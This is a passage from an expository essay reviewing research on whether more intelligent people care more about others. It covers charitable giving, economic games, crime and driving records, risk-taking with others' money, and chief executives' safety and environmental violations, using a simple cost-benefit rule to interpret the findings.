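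The genetic studies also find less evidence of a link with informal help. In Wisconsin, the genetic score for education had no clear relation to informal help. In *Genes, Cognitive Skills, and Preferences*, Graeber, Maneein and Schröder (2026) used a polygenic score for cognitive skills to study about 2,200 German adults. People with higher scores were slightly more trusting and less inclined to take revenge, and they lent money or belongings to friends a little more often. But the researchers found no robust link with altruism or with helping friends.

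The German result is weaker evidence against a link than it may seem, because the polygenic score predicts only about 11% of the variation in cognitive test results, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33. If people one standard deviation higher in tested ability were 0.15 standard deviations more altruistic, people one standard deviation higher on the polygenic score would be only about 0.05 standard deviations more altruistic (0.33 × 0.15). A study of this size could easily miss a difference that small.

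Formal giving also takes some organisation, which might explain why intelligence predicts it better. Elinder reports a similar pattern for vaccination against COVID-19, which protects others as well as oneself. More intelligent Swedes got vaccinated sooner and in greater numbers, including when he and his colleagues compared twin brothers. But the difference almost disappeared where people were sent an appointment instead of having to book one. Being sent an appointment doesn't make people care more about infecting others, so much of the gap probably came from the effort of booking.

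### Concern for others or civic habit?

Elinder and Erixson claim only that giving, voting and having an eco-friendly car each have a prosocial element, not that they are mainly prosocial. A man may vote because he thinks respectable people do, or donate because a colleague asked him to. A man who gave $20 once in four years also counted as a donor, so the main result is weak evidence of how much anyone was willing to sacrifice. The tax reduction for donors probably wasn't the main motive, since gifts did not cluster at the 2,000 kronor a year needed to qualify for it.

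Acts that nobody will hear about should depend less on reputation. Westlake, Coall and Grueter (2019), in *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour*, distributed 600 letters across 20 suburbs of Perth, Australia. They dropped half on the pavement and sent the rest to residential addresses, then counted how many came back. Richer suburbs returned more letters, and education and occupation were the features of a suburb that predicted returns. Sending on a stranger's letter brings no credit, so this is some evidence of help without an audience. But the study compared suburbs rather than individuals and did not measure intelligence.

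People's ratings of their own altruism show a link with intelligence in the same direction as the Swedish records. Elinder and Erixson matched test scores to a survey in which 581 men rated their own altruism from 0 to 10. Men who scored one standard deviation higher on the test rated themselves 0.15 standard deviations more altruistic. In the Global Preference Survey, which the economist Armin Falk and colleagues carried out in many countries, the corresponding figure was only 0.04.

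The Global Preference Survey, however, asked people how good they were at mathematics rather than testing their ability. When the Swedish men answered the same question, their answers correlated at 0.40 with their test scores, and men one standard deviation higher in self-rated mathematics rated themselves 0.11 standard deviations more altruistic. If self-rated mathematics mattered only as a rough measure of tested ability, that figure should have been about 0.06 (0.40 × 0.15). The difference may arise because some men rate themselves highly on everything, but in a sample this small it could also be chance.

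### Why laboratory games disagree

Economists often study generosity with games played for money. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. In a public goods game, several players can pay into a shared pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally among them. If there are four players and the experimenter doubles the pot, each dollar paid in returns 50 cents to every player, including the contributor, so the group as a whole gains a dollar but the contributor loses 50 cents.

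Elinder and Erixson list nine studies of intelligence that used these or similar games. Four found that more intelligent people were less generous or cooperative, three found they were more so, and two found no link. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. One of the two that found no link had only 26 participants, who rated their own intelligence.

More intelligent players could also seem less generous because they make fewer mistakes. Someone who doesn't realise that each dollar he puts in the pot costs him 50 cents may contribute without meaning to be generous. People who understand the rules better would then contribute less, even if they cared just as much about the other players. They may also realise sooner that a game is anonymous, so being selfish won't harm their reputation. In the rule from the first section, this would lower q, the chance of being held to account, and leave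 w unchanged.

The recipient may matter as well. A person who weighs needs carefully might keep $10 rather than share it with a fellow student who is just as well off, but give a lot to a famine victim.

The largest of these experiments used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects the split, both get nothing. Sandewall (2009), in *Preferences and skills Four studies into unobserved human nature and its implications*, analysed the choices of 895 Swedish twins who took a 20-minute intelligence test and played for 100 kronor. Each twin made an offer and stated the smallest offer they would accept.

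Intelligence had no relation to how much people offered. About 90% offered half, which was the most profitable choice because many players would have rejected less. Someone who offered 40 kronor could expect to earn only 31, compared with 50 from offering half. A selfish player who predicted this would have made the same offer as a fair-minded one, so the offers are weak evidence of concern for others.

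More intelligent people were slightly more willing to accept low offers. The smallest offer people would accept averaged 37 kronor, and it fell by about 3.5 kronor for each standard deviation increase in intelligence. Rejecting a low offer means giving up money to punish someone for unfairness, so more intelligent people could have accepted less because they were less angry or more interested in the money. Even people in the top 1% for intelligence gave up money over splits they disliked, turning down offers below about 28 kronor on average.

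### When cooperation pays

Researchers can use the prisoner's dilemma to distinguish cooperation that costs a player money from cooperation that earns it. Suppose each player earns $4 if both cooperate and $2 if both refuse. If only one refuses, he earns $5 and the other earns $1. In a single round, refusing always earns a player $1 more and costs the other $3. If nobody will punish him for refusing, a player should cooperate only if w, the weight he gives to the other's money relative to his own, is above one-third.

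The evidence on single games is mixed. Sandewall describes one study in which people who refused to cooperate had IQs about one standard deviation higher than those who cooperated. In another, one player chose first and the other responded. More intelligent responders were more likely to match the first player's choice, whether that was to cooperate or to refuse. They could have made more money by always refusing, so their cooperation is a sign of fairness rather than calculation.

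Repeating a game changes the total payoffs from cooperating and refusing. Suppose there is a 75% chance of another round after each one, so a game lasts four rounds on average. Suppose also that the other player cooperates until you refuse once, then refuses for the rest of the game.

1. If you always cooperate, you can expect 4 × $4 = $16.
2. If you refuse from the start, you get $5 in the first round and $2 in each of the three further rounds you can expect, which makes $11.
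3. If the chance of another round is only 20%, the game lasts 1.25 rounds on average. Cooperating then brings 1.25 × $4 = $5, and refusing brings $5 + (0.25 × $2) = $5.50.

With these payoffs, a player gains more by cooperating whenever the chance of another round is above one-third. A completely selfish player (w = 0) will then cooperate if he looks beyond the current round and expects the other player to respond in this way.

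Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, studied such games by sorting people into groups of higher and lower intelligence. They then measured how people behaved within each group (Sofianos, *Is it all a question of intelligence?*, Heidelberg University, 2019). In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both kinds of group began with similar rates of cooperation, which then rose to almost 100% in the more intelligent groups and declined in the others.

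This gap grew out of small differences in how people responded when a partner had cooperated. For example, if two players each have a 95% chance of cooperating again after a round of mutual cooperation, the chance that both cooperate in all of the next five rounds is about 60%. If each has an 85% chance, it is only about 20%.

In Proto et al.'s experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, more intelligent groups cooperated more than others, but not when the experimenters made further rounds less likely. The economics blogger pseudoerasmus (2014), in *Proto et al., “Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma”*, concluded from an earlier version of this research that intelligent people are "more likely to practise the Golden Rule". But someone who follows that rule should cooperate even when another round is less likely, so the results fit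 better with the idea that more intelligent players are better at seeing when cooperation will benefit them.

Cooperation of this kind can still do a lot of good, since business partners and neighbours deal with each other for years. But it protects only people who can respond to how they are treated. Two companies that agree to keep their prices high are cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and their customers pay more as a result. The landlord's tenants don't know their boiler is dangerous, so they cannot penalise her for the risk before it explodes.

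## Does intelligence predict putting other people in danger?

Violent crime and drunk driving put other people in danger. People with lower intelligence scores appear more often in official records of crime and accidents than people with higher scores. These records are weaker evidence about who cares less for others, because intelligence also affects what people stand to gain, what they have to lose and whether the police catch them. Experiments can separate these influences, but few include an intelligence test.

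### Crime

Joseph Schwartz and colleagues matched the intelligence scores of 21,513 Finnish men born in 1987 with nine measures of offending from official records. The men had taken verbal, mathematical and spatial tests during military service, scored from 1 to 9. The main result, quoted in Thompson's *Dull minds and criminal acts* (2015), was that men in the three lowest score bands were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction by age 21 as men in the three highest. The gap was similar for the other measures of offending and for each kind of test. The researchers found no sign that weak verbal ability mattered most, although some criminologists had expected it to.

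Offending fell fairly steadily as scores rose, except at the two ends. Men in the lowest band offended slightly less than men in the band above. Thompson suggests that some of the lowest scorers may live under the supervision of carers. A reader of his post adds that men who avoided military service never took the test, so many of the least able men may be missing from the data.

*Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, by Stewart-Williams, reports that the decline in offending levelled off or slightly reversed at the highest intelligence scores. The criminologist Travis Hirschi describes a similar pattern in his endorsement of Oleson's *Criminal Genius*, a book about offenders with very high IQs. But his endorsement isn't data, and the Finnish reversal could be chance. The top band on a nine-point scale usually contains about 4% of people, which here would be about 860 men. If 2% of them had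 a conviction, that would be 17 men, and chance could easily add or remove four or five.

In a much larger Swedish study, *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) matched the test scores of 700,514 men with their convictions for violent crimes such as assault, robbery, threats, arson and homicide. Convictions became less common as scores rose, with no such reversal anywhere in the range.

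Among the brothers in the study, men without a violent conviction scored an average of 5.2 out of 9, and men with one scored an average of 3.8. The scale's standard deviation is 2 points, so the gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, or 10 IQ points. The paper's conclusion gives the gap as more than one standard deviation, which these averages don't support. *Intelligence and Crime*, an older reference article, similarly puts the gap between offenders and other people at 8 to 10 IQ points and the correlation between IQ and crime at about −0.20.

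The coefficient in the Swedish model was −0.19, meaning that each extra point on the test moved a man 0.19 standard deviations down a bell curve representing his tendency towards violent crime. Given that about 6.6% of the full brothers had a violent conviction, the model implies that the chance of having one was roughly 6% for a man with an average score, about 2.5% for a man one standard deviation above average, and 11% for a man one standard deviation below. A low score is therefore a poor way to identify violent people, since almost nine in ten men at that lower level would have no violent conviction.

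### Brothers and shared genes

When Frisell and colleagues compared full brothers, the coefficient shrank from −0.19 to −0.10. With the smaller coefficient, a score one standard deviation above average would reduce the chance of a violent conviction from about 6% to about 4%, rather than to 2.5% as with the larger one.

Errors in the test can produce a drop like this even when family background has no effect, as the simulated sibling studies described earlier showed. Frisell and colleagues calculated that if error accounted for 10% to 20% of the variation in scores, it would have weakened the coefficient among full brothers only to between −0.17 and −0.14. So something that brothers share seems to explain part of the link, but not most of it.

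Upbringing may be part of the explanation, because the link was weaker among half-brothers who grew up together (a coefficient of −0.13) than among those who grew up apart (−0.16). Adjusting for family income, the size of the town and whether the mother was single made almost no difference, so Frisell and colleagues speculate that parenting may matter more. Norwegian records also show a link between low ability and crime, and adjusting for many features of men's families and surroundings reduces it only slightly.

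Genes could explain some of what remains, because full brothers don't inherit all the same ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Sons’ Intelligence Linked to Fathers’ Criminal History* reports that in data on more than a million Swedish men, sons of fathers with criminal records tended to have lower test scores. The researchers attributed this to genes fathers and sons share, not to the fathers' behaviour. If some genes both lower test scores and make crime more likely, intelligence and crime would be linked even if neither affected the other.

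### Are intelligent offenders harder to catch?

A conviction requires someone to report a crime, the police to find a suspect and a court to find him guilty. Frisell and colleagues think less intelligent offenders are probably easier to identify and do worse under questioning. In *Intelligence is associated with criminal justice processing*, Beaver, Schwartz and colleagues warn that limitations in earlier research may bias the link between intelligence and crime in unknown ways.

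Differences in detection would have to be very large to explain the whole Finnish result. If high and low scorers committed felonies equally often, courts would have to convict, for example, 72% of the low-scoring offenders but only 20% of the high-scoring ones to produce a gap of 3.6 to 1. Frisell and colleagues also cite earlier claims that intelligence has much the same link with the offences people admit to as with the offences on their records. People may lie to researchers too, but self-reports don't depend on whether offenders were caught or convicted. Stewart-Williams accepts that more intelligent criminals are better at evading arrest, but argues that most of the gap arises because intelligent people commit fewer crimes.

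People can commit fewer crimes without caring more about the victims. Stewart-Williams suggests that more intelligent people have more self-control, foresee consequences better and have better opportunities. Under the rule from the first section, a man with a well-paid job has less to gain from burglary (a lower b) and more to lose if he goes to prison (a higher L). He may stop burgling houses without giving any more weight (w) to the people who live in them.

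Frisell and colleagues mention some clinical studies in which the link seems to be reversed among people with psychopathic personalities, so the more intelligent ones are more violent. These studies concern an unusual group, but they fit the idea that intelligence helps people pursue whatever aims they already have.

### Driving

Driving is the clearest everyday case of putting strangers in danger. But unlike the landlord, who doesn't live above her faulty boiler, drivers usually share the danger. For them the rule needs another term:

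b > (p × S) + (w × p × H) + (q × L)

S is the harm the driver herself would suffer. Suppose she would save $30 by driving home drunk instead of taking a taxi. She thinks there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a crash that would kill both her and another driver, and she values her own life at $5 million. The first term is then $5,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = $50, which is more than the $30 she would save, so she takes the taxi even if she cares nothing for other drivers and expects no police. If she were driving a heavy lorry that would protect her in the crash, S would be close to zero, and only concern for others or fear of the police would stop her.

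Dangerous driving also puts the driver at risk, so if intelligent people drive more safely, they may be doing it for their own sake. Other drivers benefit just the same, but they might lose that protection if the driver were not also in danger.

A study of 1,109,475 Swedish men shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from injury records. Researchers followed the men for an average of 24 years after their intelligence tests and counted hospital admissions for accidental injuries. The hazard ratio for road accidents was 1.25, meaning that men who scored one standard deviation lower were admitted at 1.25 times the rate.

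| Cause of hospital admission | Hazard ratio for one SD lower IQ |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 1.53 |
| Fire | 1.36 |
| Road accident | 1.25 |
| Complications of medical care | 1.20 |
| Falling | 1.17 |

The study counted each man's own injuries. He may have caused the crash, or another driver may have hit him. A driver who killed a cyclist but was unhurt would not appear in the figures. The ratio also doesn't show whether each man was driving or how far he drove.

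The ratios for falls and medical complications are only slightly lower than the ratio for road accidents, which suggests that disregard for strangers is not the main explanation. A man who falls off a ladder rarely endangers anyone else, and medical complications arise in the care of doctors. Dangerous jobs, poor health or heavy drinking could raise all of these ratios. The result is still weak evidence that less intelligent men also cause more crashes, since the same carelessness can injure a driver and the people around him. A better study would match test scores with records of who was at fault and who was hurt.

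Drink-driving offers a more direct test, because the police record it whether or not anyone is hurt. *Reassessing Fitness-to-Drive in Drinker Drivers* compared men whom the police had stopped for drunk driving with similar men who did not drink and drive. The drink-drivers had less restrained personalities, reacted more slowly, and were worse at mental rotation, which means imagining how an object would look if it turned. Many intelligence tests include tasks like this.

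But the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short general test, did not distinguish the two groups. Doctors use it to screen for problems such as dementia, and most healthy people do well on it, so it could easily miss a difference between men of average and high intelligence. The study also included only drivers whom the police had stopped, and heavy drinking may itself have slowed their reactions.

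Intelligent people may have more occasions to drive drunk, because several studies found that they drink more often. *Intelligence, alcohol consumption, and adverse consequences* cites two British studies in which children with higher test scores grew up to drink more frequently and were more likely to have a drinking problem at some point. It adds that some of the studies with different results measured the bad consequences of drinking rather than drinking itself. More intelligent drinkers may avoid some of those consequences, perhaps because they can afford a taxi, so how much people drink is a poor guide to how much danger they cause.

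Behaviour during the pandemic is no clearer as evidence. More intelligent Swedes were vaccinated earlier, but this seems to have had more to do with the effort of booking an appointment than with concern for others.

### Harm that rarely reaches a court

A robbery victim can call the police, but some harms are spread so thinly that nobody can identify the victims. Suppose a factory manager saves money by not replacing a filter, and this gives each of a million people in a city an extra one-in-a-million chance of a fatal cancer. On average one person will die, but no doctor could say which of the city's cancer deaths the manager caused. If the law sets no limit on the chemical released, she has not committed a crime.

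The Finnish records end at age 21, before most people have enough responsibility at work to make such decisions. The Swedish study followed men until they were between 34 and 48, but counted only violent crimes. Both studies therefore leave out nearly all the harm people do through their jobs. If intelligence helps people into powerful jobs, this omission will make intelligent people look less harmful than they are.

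A few such cases could offset a large difference in crime. Suppose 36 of every 1,000 low scorers and 10 of every 1,000 high scorers commit a crime, and each crime does $20,000 of harm. The low scorers do $720,000 of harm and the high scorers $200,000. If one of the high scorers also makes a decision at work that does $520,000 of unrecorded harm, the totals are equal. Most high scorers would still be less dangerous than their group's total suggests, because one person's decision accounts for most of it.

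These figures are invented, and nobody has complete real ones. Intelligent people may also prevent a lot of harm that isn't credited to them in any record, for example by designing safer roads. Crime statistics can show who is more likely to assault a stranger, but not whether intelligent people do more or less harm overall.

### Risking one's own money

In an experiment, researchers can set the gain, the danger and the chance of being found out, so differences between participants are easier to interpret. Economists have run many experiments on whether more intelligent people take more risks with their own money. Typically, participants make a series of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, and researchers count how often they pick the safer one.

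Mistakes can make people look more or less cautious than they are. Suppose two people have the same attitude to risk, and each makes ten choices between a safe lottery and a risky one. Both prefer the safe lottery in three of the choices and the risky one in seven. One makes no mistakes and picks the safe lottery three times. The other picks the wrong lottery 10% of the time, so on average she makes (3 × 0.9) + (7 × 0.1) = 3.4 safe choices and seems more cautious. If the list instead had seven choices where both prefer the safe lottery and three where they prefer the risky one, she would average 6.6 safe choices, compared with the other person's seven, and seem bolder.

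If less intelligent people make more mistakes, the link between intelligence and caution depends on which list the researcher uses. Economists who described this problem concluded that the correlation they observed was spurious.

Even a reliable correlation between intelligence and taking personal risks would not show whether intelligence predicts putting other people in danger. A woman who bets her savings on shares may still refuse to gamble with a neighbour's. A landlord may keep all her own money in a bank account while leaving her tenants with a dangerous boiler.

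### Risking other people's money

Fund managers decide how much risk their clients will bear, and their pay can reward them for choosing too much. Suppose a manager has $100 to invest for a client. A safe investment always returns $105, while a risky one returns either $120 or $80 with equal chances. The client does better on average with the safe one, which returns $5 more than the risky one's average of $100. But if the manager receives a tenth of any gain and pays nothing towards a loss, she earns 50 cents from the safe investment and an average of $1 from the risky one.

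Competition can have the same effect. If three managers compete for a $90 bonus for the highest return and all invest safely, they split the bonus and get $30 each. A manager who switches to the risky investment has a 50% chance of winning the whole bonus, and so gets $45 on average.

*Risking Other People's Money* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2020) tested how people in a large and varied sample respond to incentives like these. In the baseline condition, participants chose how much risk others would bear and had no financial reason to increase it. Other participants had either "hedged" pay, which let them profit from extra risk while protecting them from losses, or pay that depended on winning a tournament.

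Both incentives led participants to expose others to much more risk than in the baseline condition, and Andersson and colleagues found little sign of concern for the people who would bear it. They conclude that people hardly need to be "financial psychopaths" to behave this way. General carelessness with other people's money could not explain the difference between the conditions, because it would also affect the baseline, where participants had nothing to gain.

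In the earlier working paper, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2013) report that the incentives had less effect on people with altruistic preferences and prosocial personality traits. In terms of the rule, the incentives raised b for everyone, but people with a higher w were harder to tempt.

The abstracts of both versions report results for altruism and personality but none for intelligence. Any effect of intelligence that works through altruism is probably small. Among the Swedish men who rated their own altruism, those one standard deviation higher in intelligence rated themselves only 0.15 standard deviations higher in altruism on average. If the correlation between altruism and the extra risk people imposed were −0.3, the correlation between intelligence and extra risk through altruism would be about −0.045 (0.15 × −0.3).

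Intelligence might also increase the risk that people impose on others. It takes some thought to see that a tournament rewards long shots, so more intelligent people may respond more strongly to the incentive even if they care about the investors as much as anyone else does.

### Does greater harm deter people more?

According to the rule, a person who cares at all about others should be more reluctant to act when the harm (H) is larger. An experiment published in 2021 tested this by giving participants money and letting them put some of it into a risky investment. Each unit they invested also cost another member of their group between a tenth of a unit and a whole unit, or in some rounds gave that person a benefit.

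Some participants could impose costs but could not receive them, so they had no need to protect themselves. They behaved as if they disliked harming the other person, but a large harm deterred them no more than a small one.

If people behave this way outside the laboratory, those whose decisions can harm many others are especially dangerous. A refinery manager might be about as reluctant to endanger a whole town as a cyclist is to endanger one pedestrian. But participants in the experiment could lose no more than their small fee for turning up, and the size of a harm may matter much more to people when lives are at stake. The harm was also certain once someone had invested, whereas the landlord's boiler will probably never explode.

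The results compare kinds of decision, not people of different ability. More intelligent people might be better at taking the size of a harm into account. If so, they would hold back more often than others when the harm was large, but perhaps less often when it was trivial.

### Intelligence and harm to third parties

Few experiments directly test whether intelligence predicts people's willingness to harm third parties when the consequences are real. *Homo Moralis* (Deckers, Falk and colleagues, 2016) reports one in which more intelligent participants were less willing to accept harm to a third party, both when they decided alone and when they traded in a market. Women and people with siblings were also less willing.

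Most people behaved worse in the market. In a market, two traders can both gain from a deal that harms someone else, just as the landlord and a buyer could agree on a price for the building without mentioning the boiler. Each trader may also think that someone else will make the deal if he doesn't. Fluid intelligence, as opposed to learned knowledge, partly protected people from this effect, possibly because better reasoners noticed that the harm still depended on their own choice.

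By contrast, the Australian survey of values found that only crystallized intelligence was linked to valuing benevolence. No single kind of ability accounts for both results, but they are compatible, because the survey concerns what people say is important to them and the other result concerns what they do when money is at stake.

The choice of third party also matters. Armin Falk and Nora Szech, two of the economists who wrote *Homo Moralis*, ran an earlier experiment in which people could earn money by letting a laboratory mouse die. Someone who gives up money to save a mouse probably cares about suffering, but people disagree about how much a mouse's life is worth, so someone who takes the money may still be very careful with human lives.

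*Homo Moralis* gives some evidence that intelligent people are less willing to harm others for gain, but the result needs repeating with risks to people. Researchers could repeat the experiment on other people's money and add an intelligence test. They would tell all participants how likely and how large the losses were, check that everyone understood, and keep the choices anonymous, so that participants had the same beliefs about the danger and no reason to fear punishment. If the more intelligent participants still exposed strangers to less risk, the most likely explanation would be that they cared more about what happened to the strangers.

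## Do abler executives impose more risk on others?

Crime records leave out most decisions made at work, such as whether to replace a factory's filter. Executives make or influence many of these decisions, so studying their conduct could show more about how ability relates to endangering others. The results would depend partly on who becomes an executive.

### Who becomes a chief executive

The Swedish military tests used to study giving and crime also help answer this question. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2017), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, linked the scores of about 1.3 million men to company records from 2004 to 2010. About 26,000 of the men ran a company during those years. The study left out banks, insurers and very small firms.

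The men took tests of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding at about age 18. Psychologists also interviewed them and rated what the researchers call non-cognitive ability. Men got higher ratings if they were outgoing, independent, persistent, emotionally stable and willing to take responsibility.

The median chief executive of a large company (assets above about $1.3 billion) scored higher than 83% of men in cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114, and higher than 92% in non-cognitive ability. The table gives average scores on the military's scale from 1 to 9.

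| Group | Cognitive ability | Non-cognitive ability |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 5.15 | 5.09 |
| Chief executives, small companies | 6.02 | 6.14 |
| Chief executives, large companies | 7.16 | 7.36 |
| Physicians | 7.49 | 6.37 |
| Engineers | 7.11 | 5.89 |
| Lawyers | 6.66 | 6.13 |
| Finance professionals | 6.32 | 6.21 |

Chief executives differ most from other skilled professionals in non-cognitive ability. Physicians scored higher than large-company chief executives on the cognitive tests, but about a point lower in the interviews. Adams and colleagues found that non-cognitive ability had almost twice the weight of cognitive ability in predicting who became a chief executive.

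Neither score measures kindness or honesty. A calm, persistent man who takes the initiative could use those qualities to make a dangerous plant safe or to wear down the people who complain about it.

Cognitive ability does affect how much harm a person is able to do. Men in the top two of the nine score bands made up 12% of the population but 38% of large-company chief executives, while men in the bottom six made up 75% of the population but only 31% of these executives. A man in the top two bands was more than seven times as likely to run a large company as a man in the bottom six. Very few men in any band did so (the data included only 148), but their decisions can affect thousands of workers and neighbours.

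### How promotion can distort the comparison

As described earlier, the way companies promote people can make ability and character seem linked among executives when they are not. It can also hide a real link, as an invented example shows. Two companies each have 600 able managers and 600 less able ones. Both promote one in ten of the able managers, whatever their character. Among the less able, they promote one in ten of the ruthless managers, perhaps because ruthless people hit their targets, but only one in twenty of the careful ones.

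| Managers | Ruthless before promotion | Ruthless among those promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, able | 300 of 600 (50%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Company A, less able | 300 of 600 (50%) | 30 of 45 (67%) |
| Company B, able | 300 of 600 (50%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Company B, less able | 200 of 600 (33%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

In Company A, ability and ruthlessness are unrelated among managers, but the abler executives seem more careful than their colleagues. In Company B, the abler managers really are more ruthless, but no difference remains among executives.

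The Swedish data don't include a measure of ruthlessness, so they can't show whether real companies promote people in this way. This may not matter to a board choosing between two experienced executives, because the board only needs to know how executives differ from each other. But it matters a great deal to anyone using executives as evidence about whether ability makes people more or less careful with others.

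### Violations of safety and environmental law

In the United States, companies with abler chief executives break slightly more rules that protect workers and the public. The doctoral thesis *Three Essays on Misconduct and Reporting Outcomes* (Kutter, 2022) used records of penalties that more than 50 federal agencies imposed between 2000 and 2018. Of the 2,305 listed companies in the sample, 772 had at least one violation. Together they committed 28,590 violations and paid about $57 billion in penalties. The sample excluded financial firms and regulated utilities.

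A company had about a 22.6% chance of at least one violation in a given year, or about 23.6% if its chief executive's ability score was one standard deviation higher. The same difference in ability was associated with 1.2% more violations, or 2.1% more when Kutter looked only at the 772 companies that had broken a rule at some point.

Penalties were 5% higher in the full sample and 9.4% higher among those 772 companies. These two figures are less reliable because most companies paid nothing in most years, and the logarithmic scale behind the figures treats going from no penalty to a small one as a large increase.

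The analysis compares each company with itself at times when its chief executive's score was higher or lower, so lasting features of a company, such as being in a dangerous industry, cannot explain the result. The link also held among chief executives whose predecessors had died, fallen ill or retired voluntarily. This makes it less likely that companies hired abler people because they were already planning something risky, although boards still chose the successors.

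The link appeared only for non-financial misconduct, such as unsafe workplaces, pollution and underpaying staff. Kutter found no clear link between ability and financial misconduct, such as accounting fraud or tax evasion. But only about 550 of the violations were financial, so the study could easily have missed a link as small as the one for other violations.

Chief executives may also have less influence over financial misconduct than chief financial officers do. In the thesis's second essay, which Kutter wrote with Katharina Weiß, differences between chief financial officers accounted for 43% of the variation in misreporting that the model could explain, and differences between chief executives for 27%.

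### What the ability score measures

The ability score is based on the company's performance, not on a test. Researchers first measure how efficiently a company turns inputs, such as equipment and production costs, into revenue, relative to the most efficient companies in its industry. They then remove the part of that efficiency predicted by the company's size, market share, cash flow and complexity, and credit the rest to the chief executive.

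Suppose a company is 80% as efficient as its industry's leaders, and similar companies usually reach 70%. The chief executive's score is then 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, or about 0.7 standard deviations above average.

This score can differ from IQ. For example, a good team of deputies or a popular product launched by a previous chief executive would raise it. Kutter also tried a second measure, based on how a company's shares performed relative to its industry, and again found a positive but weaker link with violations. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.06, so they cannot both be good measures of a single general ability. They may capture different talents, or at least one may mostly reflect luck.

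The Swedish data also give little reason to treat company performance as a sign of a chief executive's intelligence. Adams and colleagues followed chief executives who moved between companies and found that those with higher cognitive scores did not run more profitable companies. The estimated relationship was slightly negative, which they think was probably due to chance.

The score may also partly measure corner-cutting. If a factory manager stops paying for safety training and revenue stays the same, the factory looks more efficient. Kutter compared violations with the previous year's score, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a company can neglect safety for years before an inspector notices. The share-price measure has a similar weakness if investors reward companies for lower costs.

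### Why abler executives might break more rules

Kutter's own explanation is that abler executives gain more from breaking rules and may lose less when they do. This follows a well-known economic model of crime, similar to the rule in the first section.

Suppose two executives could each delay a $1 million ventilation system by a year and invest the money elsewhere. Both expect the delay to cost them $100,000 in fines on average, and both care enough about their workers to count the danger as another $20,000. The less able executive can earn 5%, or $50,000, so she installs the system on time. The abler one can earn 15%, or $150,000, so she delays. They care equally about their workers (the same w), but the abler executive gains more from delaying (a larger b).

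Abler executives may also be better at withholding information from regulators or influencing them. This would lower both q, the chance that the executives are held to account, and L, their loss if they are.

The same reasoning could explain why abler executives don't commit more financial misconduct. Federal law caps many fines for unsafe workplaces, so a company can predict what a violation will cost. Fines for securities fraud can reach hundreds of millions of dollars and are harder to predict. Since 2002, chief executives have also had to personally certify their companies' financial reports, but they don't have to certify workplace safety.

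This explanation fits the results, but Kutter did not measure what executives thought they would gain, how likely they thought punishment was, or how much they cared about their workers. If the explanation is right, higher fines or personal liability for unsafe workplaces should weaken the link between ability and risk to workers, even if executives' values stay the same.

Kutter also cites earlier research in which companies with abler chief executives had better social responsibility ratings. These ratings partly reflect what companies choose to disclose, so an able executive may be good at making a company look responsible while it breaks more rules.

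Ability is associated with a one-point difference in the yearly chance of a violation, so it explains little of the difference between executives. Kutter estimated a separate effect for each of 626 chief executives, and these effects accounted for over half of the model's explained variation in the number of violations. Some of this is probably chance, since the model fits a separate number to each person. But executives with more safety violations also tended to have more environmental and employment violations, which suggests that some are consistently less careful than others.

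### Executives with real test scores

*CEO IQ and Accounting Conservatism in Private Firms* (Kaiser, 2026) avoids the problems of performance-based scores by using the Swedish military tests. The study measures how cautiously companies that aren't traded on the stock market kept their accounts between 2006 and 2017. A cautious company records a loss as soon as it looks likely, but waits for firm evidence before recording a gain. For example, if a customer who owes it $100,000 seems to be heading for bankruptcy, the company reports the loss without waiting to see whether the customer goes bankrupt.

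Companies whose chief executives had higher test scores kept more cautious accounts, especially if the companies had a lot of debt. Cautious accounts protect banks and suppliers, who rely on them when deciding whether to lend money or deliver goods on credit. However, the main analysis compares different companies in the same industry, so the executives' intelligence may not be the cause. Well-run companies may both keep cautious accounts and attract intelligent executives.

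Kaiser suggests that more intelligent executives foresee losses better and are less prone to overconfidence. The paper also considers whether they could use the same foresight to hide losses under pressure, but the results don't support this. Better foresight makes p, the estimated chance of harm, more accurate. The executive has to be willing to report bad news, but he doesn't have to care more about the bank.

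Higher test scores are also associated with more borrowing. Among executives who changed companies, Adams and colleagues found that a cognitive score one standard deviation higher was associated with extra debt worth about 2% of a company's assets and with slightly more acquisitions. They tested three traits against six outcomes, so about one of the 18 results would be statistically significant by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the debt result, but it could explain the acquisitions result. The traits explained at most 3% of the differences in how executives ran their companies.

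Executives can both borrow more and keep cautious accounts, since lenders want to know early if a borrower is in trouble. But neither outcome shows how executives treat people outside the business world. A more direct study would match the same test scores with records of workplace injuries or pollution.

### Flying, disasters and military service

Other features of executives' lives also predict how much risk their companies take. In *CEO Personal Risk-Taking and Corporate Policies*, Cain and McKeon (2016) compared 179 American chief executives who had a pilot's licence with 2,931 who didn't. Most of the pilots flew small planes as a hobby, and flying small planes is over 30 times as deadly per hour as driving. The pilots' companies had more debt, made more acquisitions and had more volatile share prices, even after the researchers adjusted for pay that rewards risk.

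A taste for danger seems a better explanation than ability. People who fly small planes may be abler or richer than others, but the chief executives who flew them did not earn more than other chief executives, as they might have if they had been unusually able.

Childhood experience of disasters can make executives either bolder or more cautious. Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017), in *What Doesn't Kill You Will Only Make You More Risk-Loving*, identified the birthplaces of 1,508 American chief executives and counted deaths there from events such as floods and hurricanes when the executives were between 5 and 15. Executives who grew up with a moderate number of deaths ran companies with a 3.4% higher ratio of debt than executives whose home counties had no fatal disasters, while the ratio was 3.7% lower for those who grew up with an extreme number.

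The researchers suggest that people who live through a disaster without seeing the worst of it become less sensitive to danger, while those who do see the worst become more careful. If so, two executives who are equally intelligent and care equally about others could make different decisions because they learned different lessons about how badly things can go wrong.

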